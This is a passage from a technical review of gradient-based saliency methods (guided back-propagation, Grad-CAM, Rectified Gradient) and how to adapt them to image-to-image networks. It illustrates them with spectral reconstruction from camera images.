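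### Starting from the pixels that matter

In many applications, only part of the output image is important, and that part is a natural region for the seed. *Static IR Drop Prediction with Attention U-Net and Saliency-Based Explainability* (Zhang and Davoodi, 2024) presents a network that predicts how much voltage a computer chip loses between its power pads and its circuits. Designers want to find and fix the places with the largest loss, but an exact calculation can take hours. The network is a U-Net with attention gates, which strengthen or suppress parts of the skip connections. It takes 12 input images of 512 by 512 pixels. Three describe the current, the density of the power wiring and the distance to the power pads, and the other nine give the resistance in individual layers of the chip. The output is one image of the predicted voltage drop.

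Zhang and Davoodi selected the output pixels whose predicted drop exceeded 90% of the largest predicted drop, and averaged the plain gradients of those pixels. This gave one saliency map for each input image. They scaled all the inputs from 0 to 1 to make the maps comparable. Among the nine resistance images, they chose the one with the highest saliency and lowered its K most salient pixels by 10%, which imitates widening the wires there. They then reran the network and counted the pixels above the original threshold.

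On ten real chip designs, the number of high-drop pixels fell by an average of 18% for K = 100, 37% for K = 300 and 49% for K = 500. Five hundred pixels make up 0.2% of one input image. For comparison, Zhang and Davoodi lowered the resistance by 10% in all nine layers at the positions of the high-drop pixels. They write that the number of these pixels then rose on average, but their table shows an average fall of 3.75%, with increases in four of the ten designs. In either case, lowering resistance at the high-drop pixels worked much less well than lowering it at the pixels chosen using the gradient, which suggests that the network's estimate depends on resistance elsewhere.

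However, the same network produced both the map and the test result. Changing the inputs with the largest derivatives should move the network's output efficiently even if the network is wrong about the chip. Recalculating the voltages with a circuit solver would have tested whether the network was right. Its average F1 score for finding the areas of highest drop was only 0.52 (1 is perfect), so many of the explained pixels may not have been real problem areas.

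Averaging the gradients of a thousand output pixels takes only one backward pass, because the result equals the gradient of the pixels' average value. GBP maps are not additive, so a single pass from the average value would generally give a different map from the average of the separate maps.

### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

GBP maps for different outputs can look alike even when the seeds are completely different. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the GBP map for "cat" is nearly identical to the one for "dog". They combine GBP with a second, coarser map that does separate the classes.

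This second map, Grad-CAM, comes from the channels of a late convolutional layer. Each channel's weight is the average derivative of the class score with respect to the channel's positions. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative totals set to zero. For the classifier VGG-16, it has only 14 by 14 positions. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges it to the size of the photograph and multiplies it by the GBP map, pixel by pixel.

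Selvaraju and colleagues allow Grad-CAM to use any differentiable output in place of the class score, and their method also covers fully convolutional classifiers. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, went further and computed Grad-CAM on a U-Net, which has no fully connected layer. They replaced the class score with the sum of one class's scores over a chosen set of output pixels, which could be a single pixel, an object or the whole image. These uses conflict with Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn's conclusion that Grad-CAM doesn't apply to typical image-to-image networks, which would also rule out guided Grad-CAM. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn state that Grad-CAM requires at least one fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, and that software may return a heat map even when this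 layer is missing.

The calculation therefore works, but the averaging step is a better reason to doubt the result. Suppose a channel has two positions, and the output pixel depends on the left one with a derivative of 1 and doesn't depend on the right one. If the channel's values are 2 on the left and 10 on the right, Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 0.5 and returns a map of 1 and 5, so the position with no effect is the brighter one. Averaging is less harmful in a classifier that detects a cat anywhere in the photograph, since it may respond similarly to a feature in different places, but an output pixel in an image-to-image network usually depends on features at particular places. Vinogradova and colleagues acknowledge that their heat map for a single pixel can extend beyond the pixel's receptive field.

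In *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024) skip the averaging and multiply each position's value by its own derivative. In the example, this gives 2 and 0. On a street scene, the averaged method marked sky, trees and road as relevant to the pixels labelled "car", while the new method marked only car pixels. The results for a wisdom tooth and a kidney tumour were similar. However, Rheude and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and a map that fits the object's outline looks convincing even if the network also used the background.

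Multiplying by a GBP map removes some of Grad-CAM's errors, since the GBP map for a single output pixel is zero outside that pixel's receptive field, but the misleading weights still affect the result inside it. Grad-CAM's resolution is also poor at the bottleneck, the layer with the smallest width and height. Neighbouring positions there are 16 input pixels apart after the original U-Net's four pooling steps, and the map misses the detail that skip connections carry around the bottleneck. Using a later layer restores the resolution, but Vinogradova and colleagues found that heat maps from layers closer to the output look increasingly like the predicted segmentation.

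### Averaging maps around each output pixel

A map for one pixel may reflect a peculiarity of that pixel, and a map for the whole output mixes all the positions. A compromise is to compute a separate map for each of many output pixels, shift each map so that its output pixel is at the centre, and average the shifted maps. The average shows how far from an output pixel, and in which directions, the network typically uses information. Luo and colleagues used the same principle to measure effective receptive fields, the areas with a noticeable influence on an output pixel. They always placed the seed on the central output pixel, so they did not need to shift the maps, and they averaged over at least 20 networks with different random weights.

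Averaging can also hide real effects. If one pixel depends positively on its left neighbour and another depends negatively on its own left neighbour, the two effects can cancel in a signed average. For random linear networks, Luo and colleagues prove that the average derivative is zero at every position and that only its variance has the Gaussian shape. Measuring the extent of the influence therefore requires averaging absolute or squared values, with a separate signed average if the direction of the effect matters.

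A single map isn't a reliable substitute. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn compared GREMLIN before and after training, using one satellite image and one central output pixel, and found that training concentrated the influence near the centre. Luo and colleagues had found that training tends to spread it more widely in networks for classification and segmentation. The tasks and designs differ, but one image and one pixel aren't enough to tell whether GREMLIN behaves this way in general.

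Each map takes one backward pass, so 100 output pixels, 31 bands and 50 photographs require 155,000 passes, or a little over two hours at 20 passes per second. In a purely convolutional network, one pass can cover many output pixels if their receptive fields don't overlap. If each receptive field is 41 by 41 pixels, one can seed a grid of output pixels 41 apart, and an output of 512 by 512 pixels has room for 144 of them. This works for GBP too, even though GBP is not additive, because no hidden unit receives signals from two of the seeds. It fails in a network with a layer that connects the whole image, such as the attention step in the spectral network of Ding and colleagues.

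Even a well-computed average over output pixels may not describe any of them. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) examines a network that smooths photographs while preserving their edges. For a pixel away from any edge, the effective receptive field grew with the strength of the smoothing and stayed mostly within the object's boundary. For a pixel on a strong edge, it was small at every strength. An average over both would show a medium-sized area that matches neither, so it's better to group the output pixels, for example into edges and flat areas, and average each group separately.

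## Modified backward rules for image-to-image architectures

Guided back-propagation (GBP) has a special rule for ReLUs and uses the ordinary derivative everywhere else. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) still uses this definition. The ReLU rule is enough for a classifier made of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling. Image-to-image networks often have smooth activations, connections that carry the input past the learned layers, or attention, and some have few ReLUs. GBP still runs on these networks, but the result lies somewhere between a guided map and a plain gradient.

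Implementers must also choose which ReLUs use the guided rule. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested two versions of GBP, one that applies the rule at every ReLU and one that applies it only at the ReLUs of convolutional layers.

### Smooth activations

Swish, also called SiLU, multiplies its input z by σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both are close to the ReLU for large inputs of either sign. However, the ReLU outputs exactly zero for all negative inputs, while Swish and GELU dip below zero and then approach it again as z becomes more negative. *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) places the minimum at z ≈ −1.278 for Swish and z ≈ −0.752 for GELU. Below that point, raising the input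 lowers the output.

The slope of Swish, σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)), can be negative. At z = −2, for example, it is 0.119 − 0.210 = −0.091. With a ReLU, rectifying the arriving signal gives the same result as rectifying the product of signal and slope, because the slope is always 0 or 1. The heart study defines GBP in the first form and CLEVR-XAI in the second. With Swish, the two forms give different results where the slope is negative, so a guided rule has to specify which to use. A third possibility is to copy the ReLU's condition that z must be positive.

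| Rule for Swish at z = −2 | Arriving signal +1 | Arriving signal −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.091 | 0.091 |
| Rectify the arriving signal, then multiply by the slope | −0.091 | 0 |
| Multiply by the slope, then rectify the product | 0 | 0.091 |
| Pass a positive signal, times the slope, only if z > 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rectifying the arriving signal can send a negative signal to the layer below, which GBP never does at a ReLU. Rectifying the product prevents this, but lets through a signal that arrived negative, which GBP was designed to stop. Stopping it is not obviously right, because the unit's output at z = −2 is −0.238, so in a linear layer with an output weight of −1 it adds 0.238 to the value being explained. Requiring a positive input is closest to the original rule, but it also discards units with a substantial slope, such as 0.26 at z = −0.5. All three rules are extensions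 by analogy, and the only evidence for choosing between them would come from changing the inputs and seeing which map predicts the output better.

The choice can matter within a single system. *NTIRE 2020 Challenge on Spectral Reconstruction from an RGB Image* (2020) describes an entry that used an ensemble of one network trained with ReLUs and another trained with Swish. A guided map of such an ensemble would combine two different backward rules.

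Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, proposed a rule for GELU. If g′ is the slope of GELU, z the unit's input and s the arriving signal, the unit passes down

g′(z) · g′(s)

This generalises a variant of GBP that they had proposed for ReLUs, which passes 1 if both z and s are positive and 0 otherwise. In the earlier worked example, GBP passed a signal of 2 through h₁ and nothing through the other units, giving the map (2, −2). The variant passes 1 through h₁, so the map is (1, −1). A signal of 0.001 would have given the same map. An input pixel's influence on an output pixel normally fades towards the edge of the receptive field. Because this rule raises faint signals to 1 at every ReLU they pass through, it exaggerates the influence of distant pixels.

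The GELU version has a more serious problem in image-to-image networks. The slope of GELU at zero is 0.5, so a unit with z = 2 passes down 1.085 × 0.5 = 0.54 even when it receives no signal. When the seed is a single output pixel, every unit outside its receptive field receives exactly zero. Applied literally, the rule would fill the map with signals from units that can't affect the pixel. Setting the result to zero wherever s is zero could fix this, but a very small signal reaching the same z = 2 unit would still grow to about 0.54.

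Hendrycks and Gimpel judged the indicator-only maps by eye, on a few photographs classified by VGG-16, and mentioned only in a footnote that the GELU rule gives similar maps. They concluded from the map of a desert scene, which the network had labelled a lakeside, that bluer clouds would raise the class scores, but did not check this by recolouring the clouds.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, instead treat Swish as the input z multiplied by a gate, σ(z). Their backward pass multiplies the signal by the gate's current value and ignores the effect of z on the gate. At z = −2, a signal of +1 becomes 0.119 and a signal of −1 becomes −0.119. Because the gate is never negative, the signal keeps its sign. One could therefore add GBP's condition on the signal without first having to decide what to rectify, but their method omits this condition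 and keeps both positive and negative signals.

They also soften the ReLU during the backward pass, using Φ(z/0.6) as the gate. A unit with z = −0.3 then passes 31% of its signal, whereas the plain gradient and GBP both block it. They justify this as an approximate average over similar inputs, some of which would have switched the unit on. They compared four gradient methods with their softened counterparts on 1,000 photographs, using three classifiers and five measures of quality. The softened methods did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in seven. This is much better evidence than a few good-looking saliency maps, but the comparisons didn't include GBP, and none of the networks returned an image.

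A leaky ReLU is easier to handle. It returns z if z is positive and a small fraction of z, say 0.1z, otherwise. Its slope, 1 or 0.1, is always positive, so rectifying the signal before or after multiplying by the slope gives the same result. A signal of +1 at a negative input becomes 0.1. The remaining choice is whether to keep that 0.1, which follows the network's actual slope, or block it, as GBP would at a ReLU.

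*Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) proposes using different slopes in the forward and backward passes, for example an ordinary ReLU forward and a leaky one backward. This passes back more signals than the ordinary gradient does, whereas GBP passes back fewer. The method is meant for synthesising an image that strongly activates a unit, and the extra signals can help an optimiser activate inactive units. However, they are slightly wrong as an explanation of the present output. In the worked example, a backward slope of 0.1 would let h₃ pass 0.1, which changes the gradient from (1, −3) to (0.9, −2.9), although h₃ has no effect on the output for small input changes.

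### Networks that add a correction to their input

Many restoration networks learn only what to change. If x is the input image and c(x) the learned correction, the output is

y = x + c(x)

The derivative of output pixel i with respect to the same input pixel is therefore 1 plus the derivative of the correction. The 1 comes from the identity path, which carries the input straight to the output, and it does not depend on what the network has learned. Suppose the derivative of the correction is 0.05 at the explained pixel and 0.02 at each of its eight neighbours. The map then shows 1.05 at the centre, and after rescaling the neighbours have about 2% of the maximum brightness. They are barely visible, although their combined value of 0.16 is more than three times the learned effect at the centre.

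GBP produces the same spike because the identity path contains no ReLU. Subtracting 1 at the explained pixel removes the spike, as does explaining y − x instead of y. For a larger seed, one subtracts the seed itself. This works for both GBP and the gradient if no activation follows the addition, because the two paths then meet only at the input. The resulting map explains the correction, y − x. The output also depends on the input pixel through the identity path, so a caption that says the map explains the output would be wrong.

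A network that turns three colours into 31 bands can't add its input directly to its output, so the skip usually connects two internal layers. The network in *Modeling Mask Uncertainty in Hyperspectral Image Reconstruction* (2021) works on compressed measurements. It begins and ends with a convolution and a ReLU, and a long skip runs around the 16 residual blocks in between. If the first and last kernels are 3 by 3, the spike spreads over a 5 by 5 patch and its values depend on learned weights, so there is no fixed number to subtract.

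Blocking the long skip during a second backward pass leaves only the signal that came through the blocks. As with maps for different outputs, the maps through the skip and through the blocks add up to the full map for the plain gradient but not for GBP.

The residual blocks weaken the guided rule in another way. Each computes

x + conv(ReLU(conv(x)))

so the only ReLU is on the branch. A signal can follow the identity path down through all 16 blocks without meeting a ReLU, and a negative signal survives until it reaches the first layer of the network. HSCNN-R, the spectral network that Lin and Finlayson used, has the same kind of block. In designs like these, GBP rectifies much less than in a plain stack of layers, and one can't assume that it has removed negative signals at every stage.

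U-Net skips stack channels instead of adding them, so the copied channels pass through their own learned weights and there is no fixed spike. But the shortest route through the original U-Net has only two 3 by 3 convolutions in the encoder and two in the decoder, so it reaches only a 9 by 9 square of input pixels. A bright centre in the map may come mostly from this route. Blocking it during the backward pass reveals the wider pattern that arrives through the deeper levels, without changing the network's prediction. Deleting the skip in the forward pass would instead give the decoder inputs unlike any it was trained on.

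### Normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each channel using averages collected during training. In evaluation mode these averages are fixed, so the layer is linear and GBP needs no new rule. Some networks omit this layer. *Hyperspectral Image Reconstruction for Predicting Chick Embryo Mortality* (2024) compares four spectral networks, including EDSR, whose designers removed batch normalisation because it used memory and contributed little to accuracy.

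Other kinds of normalisation calculate the mean and standard deviation from the image being processed, which makes every value depend on many others. If a layer only subtracts the mean of a channel with N positions, a backward signal of 1 at one position becomes 1 − 1/N at that position and −1/N at all the others. These values correctly sum to zero, because adding a constant to the whole channel does not change the layer's output. But if the layer below is a ReLU, GBP removes the negative values, and the remaining signal sums to almost 1, as though the output depended on the channel's overall level.

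In a channel of 512 by 512 positions, each deleted value is only about four millionths, too small to notice in a picture. The error appears only when one sums the map or measures the effect of a uniform change in brightness. Satkiewicz and colleagues treat the mean and standard deviation as constants in the backward pass. This loses the same information, but does so consistently instead of letting the loss depend on the ReLU below.

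### Attention and gates

Attention computes a weighted average of values from different positions or channels, and it also computes the weights from the image. A softmax produces these weights by turning a score for each position or channel into positive weights that sum to 1. A backward signal can therefore travel through the values or through the weights. Suppose two positions have values of 4 and 1 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3.25. The derivatives of the output with respect to the values are 0.75 and 0.25. The derivative with respect to the first score is 0.75 × (4 − 3.25) ≈ 0.56, and the derivative with respect to the second is about −0.56.

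GBP has no standard rule for attention layers. Keeping the ordinary derivative preserves the routes through both the values and the softmax, but the signals then have mixed signs and the guided rule applies only at the remaining ReLUs. Satkiewicz and colleagues block the softmax route, so their map shows which values the layer averaged but not why it gave them those weights. The reason for the weights may be more interesting than the values in an image-to-image network, because a distant object might affect a pixel mainly by changing where the layer takes its values from. The paper's results were also weaker for the classifier with attention, which improved in 13 of 20 comparisons and got worse in five. The two convolutional classifiers improved in 33 of 40.

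The comparison of spectral networks for eggs includes two with attention, MST++ and Restormer. Restormer also has gated layers, which multiply one set of features by another. If the features are u and v, a backward signal s at their product reaches u as s × v, so it changes sign whenever v is negative. As with Swish, a guided rule could rectify either s or s × v.

### Upsampling and checkerboards

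Pixel shuffle enlarges an image by rearranging channels. To double the width and height, it takes four channels at each position and lays them out as a 2 by 2 block of pixels. The backward pass returns each signal to its original channel and position, so GBP needs no modification. But the four pixels in a block come from different kernels and can have systematically different maps. Averaging maps over all output pixels would blend these four patterns, so it is safer to average separately for each position in the block.

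Checkerboard patterns in a saliency map can also come from the encoder. A convolution whose kernel is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. If all its weights are 1 and the signal is uniform, the gradient along a row alternates between 1 and 2. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, found a checkerboard in one of their maps and attributed it to such strides. Their kernels were 5 by 5 and moved two pixels at a time, so each input pixel away from the border falls under four, six or nine kernel positions.

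In a plain gradient map, the checkerboard shows a real property of the network, which responds more strongly to some pixels than to their neighbours. Blurring the map makes it easier to read but hides this property. In a guided map, the checkerboard doesn't show this property directly, because it depends on which signals the ReLUs let through.

### Patches instead of single pixels

GBP tends to emphasise edges, which is a problem when the network relies on the brightness of uniform areas. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, addressed this by changing the input direction they examined. They trained classifiers on 250,000 synthetic grey images, each containing a circle of uniform brightness among small noisy squares. The class depended irregularly on the circle's brightness. For example, one class covered 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240, so the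 networks couldn't succeed by separating dark from light.

Instead of asking what happens when one pixel changes, they added a small multiple α of a whole pattern p to a patch of the image I and took the guided version of the derivative

∂f(I + αp)/∂α

where f is the network's output. The patterns were principal components, the directions in which patches from the data set vary most. They kept the largest value over several patch sizes and interpolated the results into a map.

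For the plain gradient, this derivative is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by the pattern's value at that pixel. For example, suppose the patch is 9 by 9 and the pattern is 1/9 at every pixel. If the pixel map is 0.02 throughout the patch, the sum is 81 × 0.02 × 1/9 = 0.18, nine times the value of any single pixel. If the patch contains an edge with 0.5 along one side and −0.5 along the other, the two sides cancel. The method can therefore bring out weak but consistent effects inside an object, but it loses spatial detail. The result also depends on the patterns, since an edge-shaped pattern would still respond to edges.

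In selected examples shown beside GBP maps, the new maps highlighted the inside of the circle. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy didn't score the maps, and they describe their main example as a successful one. The task also can't show which map is better, because every part of the circle has the same brightness. A network could determine that brightness from the pixels just inside the edge, so a map that highlights only those pixels could be correct. Two other results are better evidence that the networks used brightness. Some internal channels responded to particular brightness ranges, and the larger network still classified 97.6% of the images correctly after training on images with shuffled pixels, compared with 98.2% on the originals.

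### Rectified Gradient

GBP lets a signal of 0.001 through an active unit as readily as a signal of 10. Rectified Gradient, which Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, introduced, sets a higher bar. If a is the unit's activation and s the arriving signal, it passes s only when

a × s > τ

The threshold τ is a percentile of these products within the layer, often the 98th, so only the units with the largest positive products pass a signal. Finally, the method multiplies the map by the input and sets negative values to zero. With τ = 0, this is GBP multiplied by the input, because an active ReLU has a positive activation, so the product is positive exactly when the signal is.

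Besides inspecting the method's maps, Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 with the same corner of every photograph covered in random noise, and measured how much of each map fell on that uninformative corner. Rectified Gradient with a smoother rule at the pooling layers put the least there, while GBP and most other methods put a noticeable amount. The researchers also removed the pixels each method ranked highest, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy. A lower area under the accuracy curve meant a better ranking.

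| Ranking | Remove the top pixels and retrain (lower is better) | Keep the top pixels and retrain (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| GBP | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

In the removal test, the plain gradient multiplied by the input performs almost as well as Rectified Gradient, so the threshold may contribute little. Rectified Gradient has a much clearer advantage in the second test, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels and measures the area above the curve. GBP is only slightly better than a random ranking in either test. These results come from one small classifier with about 75% accuracy. The ImageNet comparisons were visual.

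The drawback of the final multiplication is that it gives every black pixel a score of zero. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, demonstrated this by adding black squares to half of 4,000 photographs and training a network to detect them. The network was right 99.8% of the time, but Rectified Gradient gave a score of zero throughout the squares, the only relevant part of the image. Rescaling the pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5 gives mid-grey pixels a score of zero instead. Brocki and Chung recommend leaving out the multiplication, and the map highlighted the squares when they did so.

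They had come across the problem a year earlier in a variational autoencoder, a generative network whose encoder compresses an image into a small set of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the image from them. Theirs reduced faces of 128 by 128 pixels to 400 numbers. To explain "smiling", they averaged these numbers separately over faces with and without a smile and used the difference as the seed. By eye, Rectified Gradient gave cleaner maps than GBP, and it highlighted the teeth and cheeks, while GBP highlighted the mouth and chin. The approach is of little use for explaining an output pixel, though, because the backward pass starts at the 400 numbers and never enters the decoder.

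When Rectified Gradient is applied to a single output pixel, calculating the threshold over the whole image can reduce the method to GBP multiplied by the input. For example, a receptive field of 41 by 41 pixels covers only 0.64% of a 512 by 512 image. The signal is zero everywhere else, so the 98th percentile of the products is also zero. Calculating the percentile within the receptive field avoids this. Kim and colleagues also suggest setting the signal to zero along the border before each padded convolution, because padding can produce misleadingly high activations there. This has little effect in a classifier, but in an image-to-image network that ends in a padded convolution, it makes the map for any output pixel on the border completely blank.

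The preference for positive products was also chosen with classifiers in mind. Kim and colleagues discuss a model with the output a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ and activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give contributions of 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass a signal, their rule picks a₂, while a rule based on absolute size would pick a₃. They argue that the largest positive contribution matters most because the class with the highest score wins. A network that estimates light has no winning class, and in this example a₃ has the largest effect on the output. Their maps looked worse with the absolute rule, but those maps were of class scores.

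### Separate maps for positive and negative evidence

A simple way to recover what GBP leaves out is to show the maps for seeds of 1 and −1 together, in different colours. With a single hidden layer, the two account for every active unit, but in deeper networks some effects are missing from both:

h = ReLU(x)

g = ReLU(2 − h)

y = g

At x = 1, all three values are 1, and raising x to 1.1 lowers y to 0.9. With a seed of 1, the signal passes g but reaches h as −1, where GBP blocks it. With a seed of −1, GBP blocks the signal at g. Both maps are blank, although the derivative of y with respect to x is −1, because the input acts by suppressing a unit that supports the output.

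The backward pass can keep such effects by tracking two totals, one for paths with a positive overall effect and one for paths with a negative effect. A negative weight swaps the totals, and an active ReLU passes both. In the example, x receives a positive total of 0 and a negative total of 1. Subtracting the negative total from the positive one gives −1, the true derivative. In any ReLU network, this difference equals the plain gradient.

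However, the totals can become huge because contributions don't cancel from layer to layer. With ten layers using the kernel −1, 2, −1, all units active and a seed of 1 everywhere, each interior input pixel gets a total of 524,288 in both maps, although its actual effect on the summed output is zero. Either map shown alone would suggest an enormous influence.

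## Spectral reconstruction as a worked application

Spectral reconstruction is a good test for guided back-propagation (GBP) because optics or simple algebra sometimes determines what a correct map must look like. Searches of arXiv and the web found no published work that applied GBP, modified or not, to a network that reconstructs spectra. A few studies come close. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy modified GBP, but for classifiers of greyscale images. Turan (2023), a master's thesis, applied GBP to a network that classifies hyperspectral images. *FuseVis* (2020) maps the gradients of single output pixels in networks that merge two images into one. The guided maps below are therefore derivations, and no experiment has confirmed them.

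### A camera with a diffraction grating

One can predict the saliency map in unusual detail for the system that Toivonen, Rajani and Klami (2021) present in *Snapshot hyperspectral imaging using wide dilation networks*, although they computed no saliency maps. They mounted a diffraction grating, a filter with fine horizontal and vertical slits, in front of an ordinary digital camera. Some of the light from each point in the scene goes straight through. The rest lands mainly in eight surrounding positions, one in each major direction, and lands farther out at longer wavelengths. A small white lamp therefore appears with eight short rainbows around it.

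The network takes a colour photograph of 526 by 526 pixels and returns an image of 384 by 384 pixels with 102 bands between 400 and 700 nanometres. Toivonen and colleagues collected 271 pairs of photographs and measured spectral images, trained the network on 239 of them and tested it on the other 32.

The first layer has to collect light from as far as 130 pixels away. It uses dilated convolutions, which are 3 by 3 kernels with gaps between their nine weights. At a dilation rate of 100, a kernel reads the central pixel and eight pixels 100 steps away. The layer has five kernels for each of 60 dilation rates, for a total of 8,100 weights. The same number of ordinary 260 by 260 kernels would need about 61 million. Four residual blocks with Swish activations follow, and a 1 by 1 convolution turns the 300 channels into 102 bands. The network has no ReLUs, so standard GBP software would return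 the plain gradient, and a guided map requires choosing a rule for Swish.

### What a map for one band should show

Toivonen and colleagues assume that the shift is proportional to wavelength. If light of 700 nanometres lands 130 pixels away, light of wavelength λ lands at a distance of

d(λ) = 130 × λ / 700

This gives 74 pixels at 400 nanometres, 93 at 500 and 111 at 600. At 532 nanometres it gives 99, close to the dilation rate of 100 that fits the pattern in a photograph of a laser of that wavelength. A faithful map for one band at one pixel should therefore have weight at the centre and at eight points offset from it by d(λ) pixels along the rows, the columns or both. This distance should grow by a factor of 1.75 from the first band to the last, whatever the scale of the photographs.

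The star shape alone would be weak evidence that the network had learned anything, because the first layer can read only in these eight directions, so an untrained network would also produce a map with eight arms. The network has to learn the link between band and distance through training. To test for this link, one can align and average the maps for many output pixels, find the distance with the largest positive weight for each band, and plot that distance against wavelength. The points should lie on a line with a slope of 0.19 pixels per nanometre. The 450-nanometre band should rely mainly on the blue channel 84 pixels away, and the 650-nanometre band on the red channel 121 pixels away.

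The check has limited precision because neighbouring bands are only about 3 nanometres, or half a pixel, apart, and the residual blocks blur the pattern further. If their eight convolutions are 3 by 3, the formula of Luo and colleagues gives a spread of 2.3 pixels, or about 12 nanometres.

Output pixels near the border are also unsuitable. If the output covers the middle of the photograph, the photograph extends only 71 pixels beyond it on each side. All eight copies of 700-nanometre light then fall inside the photograph only for the central 266 by 266 output pixels, which are 48% of the total. For a pixel at a corner of the output, three copies fall inside.

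A correct map also contains negative weights, which are missing from the picture of a centre and eight points. Suppose a bright point on a dark background emits light of two wavelengths, in amounts x₁ and x₂. A single-channel camera records x₁ + x₂ at the centre, and each copy has a quarter of the original strength. The least-squares estimate of x₁ uses the weights in the second column.

| Pixels | Correct weight | GBP |
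|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Each of the eight points at the first wavelength's distance | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Each of the eight points at the second wavelength's distance | −0.2 | 0 |

The centre contributes 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ to the estimate, the first eight points contribute 8 × 0.3 × 0.25x₁ = 0.6x₁, and the other eight contribute −0.4x₂, so the total is x₁. The other eight have negative weights because light at those points means that part of the brightness at the centre comes from the second wavelength.

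The GBP column assumes a network with one ReLU for each group of pixels. GBP blocks the third ReLU because its output weight is negative. The resulting map looks more like the expected star than the true gradient does, but it describes the network less accurately. Brightening one pixel in the third group by 0.1 lowers the estimate by 0.02, but the GBP map assigns that pixel zero. Checking only whether the bright spots are in the right places would therefore favour the less accurate map.

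Toivonen and colleagues also trained a version without the residual blocks, which allows a more exact comparison. It connects the dilated convolutions directly to the output, so it is linear apart from any constant terms. Its map for a given band is therefore the same for every photograph and can be calculated from the weights, which cover at most 481 positions. This version's average spectral angle, the angle between predicted and measured spectra, was 0.070, against 0.045 for the full network. The full network's gradient should probably resemble the linear version's, and the differences should show what the nonlinear blocks add.

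### The nearest published check

Hazineh, Sacchi and colleagues (2024), in *Filterless Snapshot Hyperspectral Imaging using Guided Patch Diffusion*, compared saliency maps with the optics of a different camera, which has one flat lens and a greyscale sensor without colour filters. The lens spreads light from each point into a pattern, called the point-spread function, that varies with wavelength. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, reconstructs 31 bands from patches of 64 by 64 measured pixels.

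To make a map, Hazineh and colleagues set one measured pixel to zero, reran the reconstruction and recorded how much the spectrum changed at a chosen output pixel. They repeated this for the other pixels and averaged the maps of 20 patches. Testing every pixel of a patch takes 4,096 reruns, while computing a gradient takes a single backward pass. The maps closely resembled the point-spread function of the lens, which the network had never received as an input. They also differed between models trained with different lenses, so the pattern must have come from training and not from the architecture alone.

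The accuracy results agree. Cutting the patches from 64 pixels to 32, the width of the point-spread function, reduced the peak signal-to-noise ratio only from 34.67 to 33.27 decibels. Patches of 16 pixels gave much worse reconstructions.

However, Hazineh and colleagues summed the changes across all bands, so their maps can't show whether distance matches wavelength. A network that read the right pixels but assigned their light to the wrong bands could produce the same map. Recording each band separately would have resolved this without additional reruns.

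A map with the right shape doesn't guarantee a good spectrum either. Hazineh and colleagues point out that a uniform area produces a nearly uniform measurement whatever its spectrum, because light from neighbouring points replaces the light that spreads out of each point. Their reconstructions of colour charts were noticeably worse for large squares than for small ones. In the middle of a large square, the network might use exactly the right pixels and still have no information there to distinguish the wavelengths.

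### A linear method with a known answer

The simplest way to reconstruct spectra from ordinary colour photographs is linear regression, which multiplies the three colour values at each pixel by a matrix with three columns and 31 rows, one for each spectral band. The exact attribution for a band is therefore its row of the matrix, and any attribution method should reproduce that row.

Finlayson, Lin and Kucuk (2025), in *Matrix-R Theory*, give the matrix for the part of a spectrum that the camera's response determines. If Q is the table of sensor sensitivities, with one column per sensor, and ρ the recorded colour, that part is

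Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹ρ

A toy camera with four bands has a blue sensor (B) that detects band 1, a green sensor (G) that detects bands 2 and 3, and a red sensor (R) that detects bands 3 and 4. The formula gives B for band 1, (2G − R)/3 for band 2, (G + R)/3 for band 3 and (2R − G)/3 for band 4. The correct map for band 2 is therefore ⅔ for green and −⅓ for red. The red value is negative because a higher red response suggests that more of the green response came from band 3, which both sensors detect, and less from band 2.

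Whether GBP produces this answer depends on how the network performs the subtraction. One network might compute ReLU(2G − R)/3 and another ⅔ReLU(G) − ⅓ReLU(R). For G = 0.6 and R = 0.3, both return 0.3 and both have the correct gradient. GBP gives the correct map for the first network but omits red for the second. A network may therefore still be using a colour channel that is missing from its guided map.

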